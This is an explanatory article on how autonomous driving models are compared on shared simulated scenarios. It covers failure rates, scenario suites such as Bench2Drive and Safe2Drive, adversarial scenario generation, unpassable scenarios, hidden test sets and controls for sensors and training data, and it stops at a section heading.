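# Comparing the safety of autonomous driving models on the same simulated scenarios

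## What is compared when driving models are tested in simulation?

A driving model is the software that decides how a self-driving car moves. It turns sensor data, or a description of the scene, into a planned path or into steering and speed commands. Developers and researchers compare driving models by running each one through the same simulated traffic situations and counting how often the car it controls, called the ego vehicle, crashes, leaves the road or breaks a traffic rule. Papers rank the models by the resulting percentage or score, which also depends on the code around the model, the simulator and the choice of situations.

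### What a driving model takes in and puts out

Most models in published comparisons are "end-to-end", meaning that one neural network turns sensor data into a driving plan. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the typical inputs as camera images, a navigation command and the car's own state, such as its speed. The typical output is a trajectory, a short list of future positions. *BridgeDrive* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two trajectory formats. The positions can be at equal time steps, for instance every 0.25 seconds, so that their spacing implies the speed, or at equal distances, for instance every metre, with the speed given as a separate number. Ordinary control code, called a controller, then turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

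Models differ most visibly in their sensors. HiP-AD uses only cameras, with six covering the full circle around the car. TF++ combines a forward camera view with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. BridgeDrive builds on the perception part of TF++ and adds a different planner. TFv6, the successor of TF++, can also use radar. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) published it in six configurations in *LEAD*, so the name "TFv6" alone does not identify which model someone tested. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes, the camera-only version reached a driving score of 91.6 out of 100, and the best version, with a larger network and all three kinds of sensor, reached 95.2.

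SimLingo is a vision-language model, built on a network pretrained on images and text. It drives using a single front camera and can also describe the scene in words.

PlanT 2.0 drives without sensors. The simulator gives it the true position of every nearby vehicle, pedestrian, obstacle, traffic light and stop sign, along with a picture of the road layout (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, *PlanT 2.0*, 2025). No real car has such information, but the model is useful for diagnosis because perception errors can't be the reason it crashes.

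Lao Siji and py123d_garage come from a 2026 competition in AlpaSim, a simulator built from recorded drives. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, adapted the network of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps its lane and follows the car ahead but cannot turn at intersections. Their model plans eight positions over the next four seconds. Hand-written rules then set the speed along that path ten times a second and limit it when there is a vehicle ahead. When Gao and colleagues removed these rules and passed the raw plan to the simulator's controller, the car spun out in 32 of 433 scenes; with the rules, it never did. Their competition entry was therefore the model together with its rules. Strictly, py123d_garage is the name of the competition's developer kit, but Gao and colleagues use it for the model that the organisers trained with that kit, and later sections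 do the same.

| Model | Kind | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| TFv6 | Camera, with LiDAR and radar in most versions | Cameras covering 140° or 360°; LiDAR and radar depending on the configuration |
| TF++ | Camera and LiDAR | Forward camera view of 110°, LiDAR |
| BridgeDrive | Camera and LiDAR | Front camera, LiDAR |
| HiP-AD | Camera | Six cameras covering 360° |
| SimLingo | Vision-language | One front camera, 110° |
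| PlanT 2.0 | Planner with true positions | Exact positions of objects, signs and lights; road layout |
| Lao Siji | Camera | Front camera |
| py123d_garage | Camera | Cameras |

All eight models also receive some form of route. In CARLA, the simulator used for most of them, the route is usually a series of widely spaced map coordinates called target points.

### One run from start to finish

A run is one drive by one model through one scenario, and a scenario is one fully specified traffic situation. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 scenarios built in CARLA, such as a child running across the road on a stormy night.

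Before the run, the simulator loads the town, sets the weather and places the ego vehicle at the start of its route. It renders the first camera image, plus LiDAR and radar readings for a model that uses them, and passes these to the model with the ego vehicle's speed and next target points. The model returns a plan, and the controller converts it into steering, throttle and brake. The simulator then advances the ego vehicle, the other cars and the pedestrians by a fraction of a second. It renders a new image from the ego vehicle's new position, and the cycle repeats ten or more times per simulated second. Throughout the run, a scoring program checks for collisions, red light violations and departures from the lane. The run ends when the ego vehicle reaches the end of its route, strays too far from it or stands still for too long.

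Sahu and colleagues tested TFv6 in the child scenario (they call the model LEAD, after the paper that introduced it). On the recorded trace, the child came into camera view at 2.55 seconds. The car alternately braked and accelerated, and hit the child at 3.75 seconds, at 20.7 km/h. SimLingo approached much faster. The child came into view at 2.45 seconds, and the car hit the child at 3.10 seconds, at 35.9 km/h. Although the scenario was the same, TFv6 had 1.2 seconds to react and SimLingo only 0.65, because each model's earlier driving determined the car's position and speed when the child came into view.

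### Closed-loop, open-loop and in between

The child scenario is a closed-loop test, a simulation in which each action of the model changes what it sees next. Small errors can build up. Yang and colleagues give the example of a slight drift from the lane centre that grows until the car leaves the road. Closed-loop tests need extra computing time because the simulator has to produce new sensor data at every step.

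An open-loop test avoids this by giving the model recorded sensor data and scoring the plan it returns, which never affects what comes next. For years the usual score was the average distance between the plan and the path that the human driver took. *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), a post by KE:SAI, a research group that co-organises the AlpaSim competition, shows that a dangerous plan can get a better score than a safe one. Suppose the human drove at 100 km/h. A plan that stays in the lane at a safe 70 km/h falls another 8.3 metres behind every second, and its average error is 18.75 metres. A plan that keeps the speed but swerves 1.8 metres to the right, off the road, has an average error of only 0.90 metres. Distance scores can also reward a model that ignores the road. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), about 75% of the scenarios in nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, are straight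 driving, and a network given only the car's own motion matched the best published distance errors on it.

NAVSIM was designed to address these problems with a one-shot simulation. The model receives real sensor data once and commits to a four-second plan. A simple vehicle model then follows that plan at ten steps per second while the other road users follow their recorded paths. A plan scores zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision with another road user or leaves the road, even if the plan stays close to the human driver's path. This is still an open-loop test because the model never sees the consequences of its plan. Four seconds is also too short for errors to compound.

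Closed-loop simulators come in two main types. CARLA is a simulator of the first type, which uses a game engine to draw towns, cars and pedestrians. Researchers can build their own scenarios in it, including ones too dangerous or rare to stage on a road, and its traffic reacts to the ego vehicle. However, its images don't look like real camera images, so a model trained on real images may do poorly in CARLA, and vice versa.

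AlpaSim and HUGSIM rebuild recorded drives as three-dimensional scenes and re-render them from wherever the ego vehicle goes. The images are close to photographs only near the original path, so AlpaSim keeps the ego vehicle within 4 metres of that path on either side, according to *Argus* (2026). In the part of the AlpaSim competition that Gao and colleagues used, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. If the ego vehicle stops correctly but sets off later than the human driver did, the car behind can therefore hit it. HUGSIM updates the surrounding vehicles at each step so that they react to the ego vehicle, according to *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026).

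### From single runs to failure rates

A scenario family is a group of scenarios of one kind that differ in their details, and a scenario suite is the fixed set of scenarios that every model drives. The Safe2Drive suite has 100 scenarios in three families: 75 work zones, 10 scenarios in which pedestrians step into the road, and 15 in which a parked vehicle, a building or a corner hides a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. Testing two models on the suite takes 200 runs.

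The failure rate is the share of runs in which a defined unsafe or undesirable behaviour occurs. If failure means a collision, TFv6 failed in 43 of its 100 runs and SimLingo in 45. The totals are close, but the models differ more within scenario families. In work zones, TFv6 collided in 27 of 75 runs and SimLingo in 34. In the other two families combined, TFv6 collided in 16 of 25 runs and SimLingo in 11.

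Which model comes out ahead depends just as much on how failure is defined. Sahu and colleagues also report the success rate, the share of routes that a model completes without a counted infraction. SimLingo's success rate was 48% and TFv6's was 37%, although SimLingo collided slightly more often. Their driving scores, which multiply the completed share of the route by a penalty for each infraction, were nearly the same, at 41.00 for SimLingo and 39.95 for TFv6.

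A model's results depend partly on two random seeds. The traffic seed is the number that sets the random behaviour of the simulated traffic, so the same scenario can end differently with another seed. The training seed sets the randomness in the model's training. Nguyen and colleagues trained each TFv6 configuration three times with different training seeds and reported the average, so each reported result combines three slightly different models.

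### Why not simply count crashes on the road?

Serious crashes are too rare for road testing to measure a driving model's safety quickly. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how many miles a self-driving fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. On US roads in 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven. If a fleet's true death rate per mile is $F$, its chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is $(1-F)^n$. When $F$ equals the human rate, this chance falls to 5% at 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

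That is the easy case, since it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Reported crashes of any severity are far more common than fatal ones, so showing the same improvement for them would take 65 million miles.

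These numbers are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly. When two driving models are compared, both rates are uncertain, and Kalra and Paddock point out that this requires even more miles. Including both uncertainties in their formula gives roughly 25 billion miles for each model if one has the human death rate and the other's is 20% lower.

Fleets have grown since 2016. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Waymo ran robotaxi services in ten US cities by early 2026. An operator of that size can collect enough miles to compare crash rates, but a developer choosing between two versions of a model this week has no road miles for either.

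Random simulated traffic would produce serious events almost as rarely as real traffic does, so the suites leave out the uneventful miles. Every scenario in Safe2Drive contains a hazard, so 100 runs were enough to produce more than 40 collisions per model.

### Three claims that comparisons often mix

Concentrating hazards in the test scenarios reveals differences between models quickly, but it also changes what a failure rate means. The claim that model A beat model B can mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

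The narrowest claim is that model A did better on these scenarios. We can establish this by counting outcomes, although repeating the same runs might give a different result.

A broader claim is that A would do better on new scenarios of these kinds. The suite then serves as a sample, so it needs enough varied scenarios that the models did not see in training, which popular suites often lack. Models usually train in the same CARLA towns in which Bench2Drive tests them, and *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) describes Bench2Drive as closer to a training benchmark for that reason. On Bench2Drive, the TFv6 version that Sahu and colleagues tested leads SimLingo by 94.70 to 85.07 in driving score. That lead disappears on Safe2Drive, which uses the same simulator. Safe2Drive has a different mix of hazards, so the result does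 not show that TFv6 would lose its lead on new scenarios of the Bench2Drive kinds, but it does show that a large lead on one suite may not carry over to another.

Most people care about whether A is safer on the road. Liu, Wang and colleagues test this separately from performance on set scenarios. Their scenario test works like a driving-licence exam, with a pass or fail for each scenario. A second test estimates the crash rate in simulated natural traffic, $P(\text{crash}) = \mathbb{E}[P(\text{crash} \mid x)]$, where $x$ is a traffic situation and the average weights each situation by how often it occurs in real driving. To save time, the simulator makes dangerous situations more frequent than they really are, and the calculation corrects for this.

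A suite like Safe2Drive doesn't weight its scenarios by how often they occur in real driving. Three quarters of them are work zones by design, but no driver spends three quarters of their risky moments in work zones. Even with correct weights, a model might behave differently on a real street than in the simulator. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), another CARLA study, explicitly does not claim that its results transfer directly to real-world deployment.

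## Which scenarios should every model face?

Even when every model drives the same scenarios, the choice of scenarios can favour one model. Bench2Drive, the suite on which TFv6 leads SimLingo by nearly ten points, illustrates how scenarios are chosen. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) built it because the official routes of the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving models, did little to tell models apart. Those routes are 7 to 10 kilometres long with many hazards, and the participating models scored below 10 points out of 100.

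The driving score explains much of this, because its penalties multiply. Running a red light reduces the score to 70% of what it was. Jia and colleagues give the example of three drives that each complete 90% of a route but run zero, one and two red lights, and so score 90, 63 and 44.1. On a long route, a model that runs ten red lights keeps only $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%, of its score, and one that runs five keeps 17%. Both scores are very low, although the second model runs half as many red lights. On ten separate short routes with one light each, the same two models would average 70 and 85. A long route can also hide what a model is bad at, because a car that gets stuck at the first construction site never reaches the hazards after it.

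Bench2Drive's 220 routes are each about 150 metres long and contain one interaction. There are 44 kinds of interaction, such as a car cutting in on a highway or a parked car opening its door, and each kind has five routes in different towns and weather. With only five routes, the result on one route changes the success rate for its kind by 20 percentage points, so Jia and colleagues also group the kinds into five skills. Merging covers 16 kinds and giving way only two, so improving a model's merging can raise its overall score far more than improving how it gives way.

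### Where suites get their scenarios

Designers arranged Bench2Drive's hazards by hand. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveE2E*, recorded traffic scenes from 100 hours of roadside video and rebuilt 800 of them in CARLA. A third approach is to generate scenarios automatically. SafeBench provides routes on which a generator controls a vehicle or pedestrian that endangers the ego vehicle. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, used software that turns a plain-language request into a set of scenarios that differ in one measured quantity, such as the width of a gap.

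None of the suites in this table keeps its test scenarios hidden.

| Suite | Size | Source | Other road users | What developers can see beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | 220 routes, 44 kinds of interaction | Designed in CARLA | Simulated traffic that reacts | Test routes and a training set of 13,638 clips |
| Fail2Drive | 200 routes | Familiar CARLA routes and altered copies of them | Simulated traffic that reacts | Test routes and code |
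| SafeBench | 8 kinds of situation, 10 routes each | Modelled on US accident types | One road user attacks the ego vehicle | Routes and code |
| DriveE2E | 800 scenes at 15 intersections | Roadside video from Beijing, rebuilt in CARLA | Repeat their recorded paths | Expert recordings of the 800 scenes |
| Bulat and colleagues' families | 82 variants in 7 families | Generated from text requests, then measured | Parked obstacles; oncoming cars in two families | All families and results |

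Scenarios built from real recordings are also a selected sample. The roadside cameras in DriveE2E are mounted high enough to record vehicles that a car's sensors would miss. But Yu and colleagues scored each recorded path for completeness and compliance with traffic rules, and discarded scenes with low scores. That probably removed some of the rule-breaking drivers who make real intersections dangerous. The other road users in DriveE2E also don't react to the ego vehicle, because Yu and colleagues found the available models of reactive traffic too unstable for dense intersections.

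*Argus* presents a camera model trained mostly in simulation and reports its results on AlpaSim, HUGSIM, NavSafe-∞ (a collection of safety-critical scenarios) and Odyssey (which can run with reactive traffic). The smaller version of the model beat every camera model trained by imitating human drivers, except on Odyssey with reactive traffic, so a paper that used only that setting would have reported a different winner.

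The effect also appears within a single simulator. In one of Bulat and colleagues' scenario families, a vending machine sticks out 0.49 to 0.68 metres into the lane. HiP-AD passed it cleanly in 20 of 36 runs, while SimLingo hit it in all 36. In another family, where the machine stands with two waste bins at the edge of an otherwise open road, SimLingo passed cleanly every time, but HiP-AD began to fail once the objects reached about 0.75 metres into the road. Testing on only one of these families would make one model look clearly better at handling roadside obstacles, which would be misleading.

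### Scenarios searched for against one model

Generators like those used with SafeBench search for scenarios in which a car crashes, so they need a driving model to test against. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, trained a program to control the vehicles around the ego vehicle. The program was rewarded for putting the ego vehicle at risk, and a second signal steered it away from situations in which a crash was physically unavoidable. It practised against the same driving model for 3,000 episodes on each of SafeBench's 80 routes, and the researchers kept the ten most dangerous episodes per route. They then ran these 800 scenarios on three models.

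These three models are much simpler than those in the previous section. Each receives only four numbers, such as its speed and whether there is a vehicle ahead, and each is named after the reinforcement-learning method used to train it: SAC, PPO or TD3. The search targeted SAC, which collided in 94.6% of runs. PPO collided in 88.5% and TD3 in 85.0%.

That ordering alone doesn't prove that the search was unfair to SAC, which might simply be the worst driver. For left turns across oncoming traffic, Ruan and colleagues also ran their search against Autopilot, CARLA's built-in driver, which allows a stronger test. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

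| Search target | SAC | PPO | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 99 | 83 | 85 |
| Autopilot | 79 | 88 | 57 |

Both rows use the same generator and traffic situation, but the target differs. When SAC is the target, SAC looks worst, and PPO and TD3 look about equal. When Autopilot is the target, PPO looks worst, 31 points behind TD3.

A model can still outperform others on scenarios found by searching against it. Autopilot collided in only 11 of the 100 left turns that the program found against it, fewer than any of the six other systems that drove them. But on scenarios from KING, an older generator that also searched against Autopilot, Autopilot collided 9 times, while AIM-BEV, a planner that receives the true positions of other vehicles, never did. A much better driver can therefore still do better on scenarios aimed at it, but among drivers of similar quality the choice of target can determine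 the ranking.

The choice of traffic generator also matters. In *CrashDojo*, Jing, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran five planners on the same 200 recorded scenes with four traffic generators. Their own generator, also called CrashDojo, uses the road layout and accident statistics to decide before the run which vehicle will cause trouble and how, for example by braking ahead of the ego vehicle or cutting in. During the run, it updates that vehicle's path every half second to adapt to the planner being tested. The table shows how many of 100 runs ended with the ego vehicle touching another vehicle, for the scenes from nuPlan, a large set of recorded drives.

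| Planner | CrashDojo | SAFE-SIM | CCDiff-DDPM | CCDiff-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 55 | 60 | 26 | 30 |
| Flow Planner (learned) | 60 | 51 | 17 | 20 |
| IDM (rules) | 66 | 66 | 46 | 43 |
| STRIVE (rules) | 59 | 38 | 18 | 19 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 52 | 59 | 42 | 39 |

PDM-Closed had the fewest collisions in CrashDojo's traffic but came fourth of five in both versions of CCDiff. On the other 100 scenes, which come from nuScenes, it had the fewest collisions or tied for the fewest, whichever of the four generators was used. So a ranking can stay the same when the generator changes, but nobody can tell in advance whether it will.

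Adapting the attacker to each planner treats the planners more evenly than replaying crashes found against one of them, but some asymmetries remain. Jing and colleagues set the strength of the attack using IDM as the test planner, so it is tuned to how IDM responds. Of the 200 planned attacks, 164 were changes of speed by a vehicle in the ego vehicle's path, which favours planners that are good at keeping their distance. The collision counts also include many collisions that don't involve the attacking vehicle. In CrashDojo's traffic on nuPlan, the three rule-based planners had a collision in 177 of 300 runs, but collided with the attacking vehicle in only 29. The remaining vehicles follow their recorded paths regardless of what the ego vehicle does, which may account for many of the other collisions.

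A common answer to the problem is to average results over several models. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo et al., 2025) presents a generator called SCENGE, in which a language model uses traffic rules and a list of accident types to create a threat, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck. The software then shifts the paths of four background vehicles so that they block the ego vehicle's view and escape routes. Across 800 scenarios, SAC, PPO and TD3 collided in 82.0% of runs on average, against 75.1% for the next best generator. The scenarios are therefore hard for more than one model, but they may not be equally hard for each, since the average would be the same whichever model crashed most.

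Liu and colleagues also tested LMDrive, a model that follows written driving instructions, on SCENGE's scenarios. Its driving score fell from 87.7 on ordinary routes to 80.4, with a spread of 5.5 points. Scenarios that make small controllers crash four times out of five can be only moderately difficult for a more capable system, so a suite tuned to weak models may show little difference between strong ones.

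### A symmetric design

A fairer approach is to search against every model in the comparison and then run every model on everything the searches find. Let $f_{ij}$ be the failure rate of model $i$ on the scenarios found against model $j$. With $n$ models, the score of model $i$ is its average over all the sets:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_{ij}$$

Suppose two models, A and B, produce these failure rates (the numbers are invented):

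| | Found against A | Found against B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Model B | 20% | 50% | 35% |

On the first set alone, B fails a third as often as A, but on the second set alone, A looks safer. Over both sets, one aimed at each model, B's failure rate is 10 points lower. The failure rates on scenarios aimed at the other model provide a second check, and here they also favor B, with 20% against 30% for A.

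Each search needs the same number of attempts and the same rule for deciding which scenarios to keep. If each search kept only the scenarios in which its target crashed, both models would fail 100% of their own sets by construction, and only their results on each other's sets would be informative. The comparison is also worth repeating with a second scenario generator, because the choice of generator can change the models' ranking.

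Ruan and colleagues needed about 15 hours on two graphics cards for each of SafeBench's eight kinds of situation, so a full search against one simple model takes around 120 hours if the kinds run one at a time. Three models would take 360 hours of searching, followed by 7,200 runs. Models that process camera images need far more computation per run.

Searching against a system that isn't in the comparison takes less computation. This removes the direct advantage but can leave an indirect one. TFv6 and BridgeDrive were both trained on recordings of a rule-based driver, PDM-Lite, so a search against PDM-Lite would probably find weaknesses that both models picked up from it and that a model trained on another driver's recordings lacks.

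### Scenarios that nobody can pass

Searches for test scenarios reward crashes, and the easiest crash to produce is one that no driver could avoid. Unavoidable crashes make models look more alike because every model fails them. If a share $q$ of the scenarios in a suite is impossible to pass and a model fails a share $f$ of the rest, its measured failure rate is $q + (1-q)f$. With $q$ at 20%, two models that fail 10% and 5% of the passable scenarios have measured failure rates of 28% and 24%, so the second looks only slightly safer even though it fails half as many of the passable scenarios.

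Ruan and colleagues limited the problem with a physical calculation that their program repeats at every step. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at speed $v_r$ behind a car travelling at $v_f$, and the strongest braking available to the two vehicles is $a_r$ and $a_f$. Comparing their stopping distances gives the smallest gap at which braking can still prevent a collision:

$$d = \frac{v_r^2}{2a_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_f}$$

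Ruan and colleagues assume that the ego vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² and the other car at 4 m/s². If both are driving at 54 km/h, the gap has to be at least 9.4 metres for braking alone to prevent a crash. The calculation also accounts for how far the ego vehicle could swerve before the impact. An ordinary car on a dry road can brake more than twice as hard as 3 m/s², so the calculation excludes some avoidable crashes. It also treats the ego vehicle as reacting instantly, so it includes some crashes that leave a real system no time to respond.

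Thirty licensed drivers watched videos of SCENGE's scenarios and rated their plausibility at 4.77 out of 5, but this doesn't show that the accidents could have been avoided.

Bulat and colleagues instead measured whether the car could fit through. In one family of scenarios, two parked cars narrow a corridor in 12 steps, from 3.64 metres to completely closed. The software measures each width and accepts a placement only if it is within 5 millimetres of the plan. It then compares the width with a fixed minimum of 2.30 metres, which covers the ego vehicle's body (1.84 metres) plus an allowance on each side for the mirror and some clearance. Wider variants count as passable. Narrower ones count as blocked, and the correct behaviour is to stop. They included four blocked variants so that a model can't do well by driving into every gap.

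The minimum width for a passable corridor is a convention. One 2.07-metre corridor counted as blocked is wider than the car, and one version of PlanT 2.0 drove through it three times without touching anything. When Bulat and colleagues counted this width as passable, and separately when they varied their rule for moving traffic, the best and worst models kept their ranks and only the middle of the ranking changed.

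Moving traffic is harder to certify because the gaps between simulated cars don't exactly match the plan. Two of the families test left turns through a stream of oncoming cars. For each variant and traffic seed, the software measures the time gap the cars left at the crossing point before the ego vehicle entered. It compares this gap with the time the car needs to cross from a standstill, roughly two seconds, plus a margin of half a second. The correct action is to go if the gap is long enough, and to wait if it is too short even for a car that is already rolling. Bulat and colleagues report the cases in between separately. The correct action can be certified only after the runs, based on the traffic each model met.

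### Why a reference driver's success is a poor check

Researchers usually test whether a scenario is passable by having a reference driver try it, normally one with access to the simulator's true positions. Fail2Drive does this with PDM-Lite. Jia and colleagues recorded Bench2Drive's training data with Think2Drive, the only such driver at the time that could handle all 44 kinds of interaction.

If the reference driver succeeds, a way through exists, but the driver may have used information that the tested models lack, such as the position of a pedestrian behind a parked van. A failure doesn't prove that the scenario is impossible, because the reference driver has weaknesses too. PDM-Lite hit the vending machine in all 36 of its runs, although every variant left at least 2.32 metres free and HiP-AD got past in 20 runs. PDM-Lite avoids obstacles by shifting its route sideways by a scripted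 amount, and it can do this only for obstacles on its list. Bulat and colleagues couldn't use it in a scenario family with street barriers, because the barriers weren't on the list.

A check that relied on PDM-Lite would have thrown out the whole vending machine family as impassable. This would have most helped TFv6 and BridgeDrive, which learned from PDM-Lite and hit the machine in every run. Checking scenarios with a reference driver tends to remove those where models trained on that driver fail as it does, and to keep those it prepared them to handle. When a reference driver fails, evaluators should measure the scene or try other drivers before removing the scenario.

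### Broken scenarios

Some scenarios don't happen as designed. Before running any model, Bulat and colleagues placed each of 23 candidate roadside objects in the simulator, let it settle and checked its position. Two had already failed checks on paper. Another seven had passed those checks but tipped over, rolled away, sank or fell through the road in the simulator, leaving 14.

Two scenario variants still had defects when the runs began. In one, the vending machine toppled as soon as the simulator placed it, before any car arrived. In the other, the oncoming cars appeared only 0.45 seconds apart and crashed into each other before the ego vehicle reached the junction. Bulat and colleagues excluded both variants from every model's score and recorded the evidence. Both defects occurred before the ego vehicle arrived, so they can be identified without knowing which model did well. Someone who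 looks for defects only in the scenarios where a favoured model failed will find some, and excluding those scenarios would bias the comparison toward that model.

A less obvious defect in generated traffic is that the attacker may behave impossibly. In Jing and colleagues' runs with learned planners on nuPlan scenes, the attacking vehicle collided with a third vehicle in 10.5% of runs with CrashDojo, 20.0% with SAFE-SIM and 52.0% with CCDiff-DDPM, which controls several vehicles at once. CrashDojo checks each short stretch of the attacker's path for such collisions and for impossible acceleration, but if every candidate path fails, it uses the least bad one and the run still counts. A stricter study could exclude these runs, though it would have to exclude the whole scenario for every model, because the attacker adapts to the planner and may behave impossibly against only some planners.

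### Hidden test sets

Even a well-built scenario becomes less useful once models have trained on it. Ruan and colleagues trained the SAC model further on dangerous scenarios from eight of the ten routes for each kind of situation. On the two remaining routes, its collision rate fell from 85.4% to 7.2%. After training on scenarios from ChatScene, another generator, the rate was 13.4%. In a similar experiment with SCENGE, Liu and colleagues reduced the collision rate to 3.1%.

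The improvement carried over to routes that the model hadn't seen, which is good for a developer but a problem for comparisons. Training changed the same model's result by a factor of almost twelve, more than most differences between competing designs. If only one team has trained on the kinds of scenario in a suite, the comparison mainly measures that difference in training. Part of the gain may also come from the model learning to stop, since a car that stands still rarely causes a collision. Ruan and colleagues note that this can happen when a model is trained this way for too long, and they accepted only versions that completed more than 30% of the route.

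Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on it. Ruan and colleagues evaluated a version of their model every 50 training rounds and reported the best. When the same scenarios are used both to choose a version and to report its result, the result is too good on average, because the best score is partly due to luck. Suppose nine versions all had a true collision rate of 10% and each drove 320 scenarios. The random error of each measurement would be about 1.7 points, and if the errors were independent, the lowest of the nine measured rates would be about 7.5% on average. This bias grows with the number of versions a team tries on a public suite.

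The remedy is a hidden test set. The organisers keep the scenarios private, run the models that developers submit, and return only the scores. They need to limit the number of submissions, since every score reveals something about the test. Developers can still use public scenarios of the same kinds during development, as long as the final comparison doesn't use them. Where no hidden set exists, the next best option is a suite that wasn't used in training. The Argus model learned to read camera images from scenes that AlpaSim had rebuilt, so its lead on HUGSIM and NavSafe-∞, which weren't used in that training, is better evidence than its lead on AlpaSim.

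When scenarios are hidden, outsiders can't check them for problems such as toppled vending machines, and a developer who gets back only a score doesn't learn what went wrong. Organisers can address both problems by publishing each hidden set after the comparison and replacing it with a new one. Generating scenarios is now fast enough for this. Liu and colleagues report about 0.024 hours of graphics-card time per scenario, so a new set of 800 would take less than 20 hours, plus the time needed to check that each scenario is passable.

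## What must be the same for every model?

Two models can drive the same hidden scenarios and still differ in their sensors, training data, control code and the effort that went into tuning them. The purpose of a comparison determines which of these differences it has to remove. A city choosing a robotaxi service wants to know which complete system, including its sensors, drives more safely. A researcher who claims that a new training method works better has to give the old and new methods the same sensors and data, or differences in those could explain the result.

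Safe2Drive compares complete driving systems, which differ in their sensors, networks and training data. TFv6 drove with three cameras, LiDAR and radar, while SimLingo used only a camera. In clear daylight, SimLingo hit fixed objects in 6 of 34 runs and TFv6 in 9 of 34. On stormy nights, SimLingo hit them in 16 of 33 runs and TFv6 in 7 of 33. Sahu and colleagues suggest that driving in bad weather may require LiDAR and radar. The results are consistent with that explanation but can't establish it, because the networks and training data also differ. A better test would compare the camera-only version of TFv6 with the version that has all the sensors.

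*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) compares methods by training five planners on the same 950 recorded scenes, running them through the same controller and scoring them with the same code. A difference in score therefore has fewer possible causes.

| | Comparing systems | Comparing methods |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios, simulator, scoring code | Same | Same |
| Sensors | Each system's own | Same |
| Training data | Each system's own, without the test scenes | Same |
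| Control code | Each system's own | Same |
| Computing power in the car | Same upper limit | Same hardware |
| Tuning | Same number of submissions | Same number of attempts |

### Sensors and privileged information

*Bench2Drive-Plan* also tests how much a planner gains from knowing the true positions of everything around it. PLUTO, a planner that gets this information from the simulator, had a driving score of 64.74. With features computed from camera images instead, it scored 61.37. VAD, a widely used camera model from 2023, scored 44.31 with its cameras and 48.76 with true positions. Perfect information therefore added three to four points, while PLUTO and VAD differed by 16 to 17 points when both had the same kind of input. The test covers only one pair of planners on one suite, but it shows that a large gap between a planner given true positions and a camera model can come mostly from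 other differences between them.

A comparison can be fair even if the models receive different images, because a model trained with one camera arrangement may fail with another for reasons unrelated to its driving. When Gao and colleagues ran rival models in AlpaSim, they converted the simulator's images to match the camera positions and frame timing each rival had trained with.

### Route hints

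Target points tell a model where to go. Jaeger (2023) found in *Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models* that models also learn to use them as a shortcut for recovering from steering errors. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) adds that such a model steers toward a target point even when the point is off the road. To discourage this, KE:SAI removed each of py123d_garage's three target points 91% of the time in the last stage of training, so about 75% of the samples had none.

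*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) measured the score a car can get from the hints alone. On a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive, a program that ignores all sensors and drives toward the next target point at a constant 18 km/h scored 48.57, compared with 52.37 for VAD and 53.42 for UniAD, another widely used camera model from 2023. Including such a baseline in a comparison shows how many of the points come from following the route.

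The hints should also resemble those in the training data. In Bench2Drive's training recordings, the target point is typically 4.94 metres ahead of the car, but in the tests UniAD's target point was typically 64.6 metres ahead. Moving the target point closer raised the scores of both UniAD and VAD by six to seven points. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because with ten routes a single route can change the average by up to ten points.

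On Odyssey, py123d_garage scored 55.2 and Lao Siji scored 49.4. Part of that lead may come from better directions, because py123d_garage received target points from the recorded route.

### Training data and test scenes

The same Odyssey comparison could favour Lao Siji, because Gao and colleagues trained it partly in reconstructed nuPlan drives, and 68 of Odyssey's 100 routes come from recordings used in that training. They checked whether Lao Siji did better on those routes, relative to the other models, and found an advantage of 1.4 points, plus or minus about 13. An advantage larger than the 5.8-point gap between the two models could therefore have gone unnoticed. Developers can avoid this problem by checking before training that no recording is used for both training and testing. Comparing lists of scenes isn't enough, because two scenes cut from one drive can share the same street and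 weather.

Training in the simulator affects a model's score even when the test scenes differ from the training scenes. Gao and colleagues tested four planners that had never trained in AlpaSim, and each scored zero in at least half of the 433 scenes. The two models that had trained there, py123d_garage and Lao Siji, scored zero in 63 and about 35 scenes respectively. The scores therefore reflect each planner's familiarity with the simulator as well as its quality.

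The amount of training data doesn't fully describe what a model learned from. *Learning to Drive in a Day* reports that py123d_garage, trained on about 1,800 hours of public driving, beat NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, trained on 80,000 hours of the company's own data. This is a fair comparison of complete systems, but it doesn't show that KE:SAI's method would still win if both models had the same data. Two datasets with the same number of hours can also differ in value. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) found that the driving style of the expert who recorded the data affects the score of the model that imitates it.

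### The code between the plan and the steering wheel

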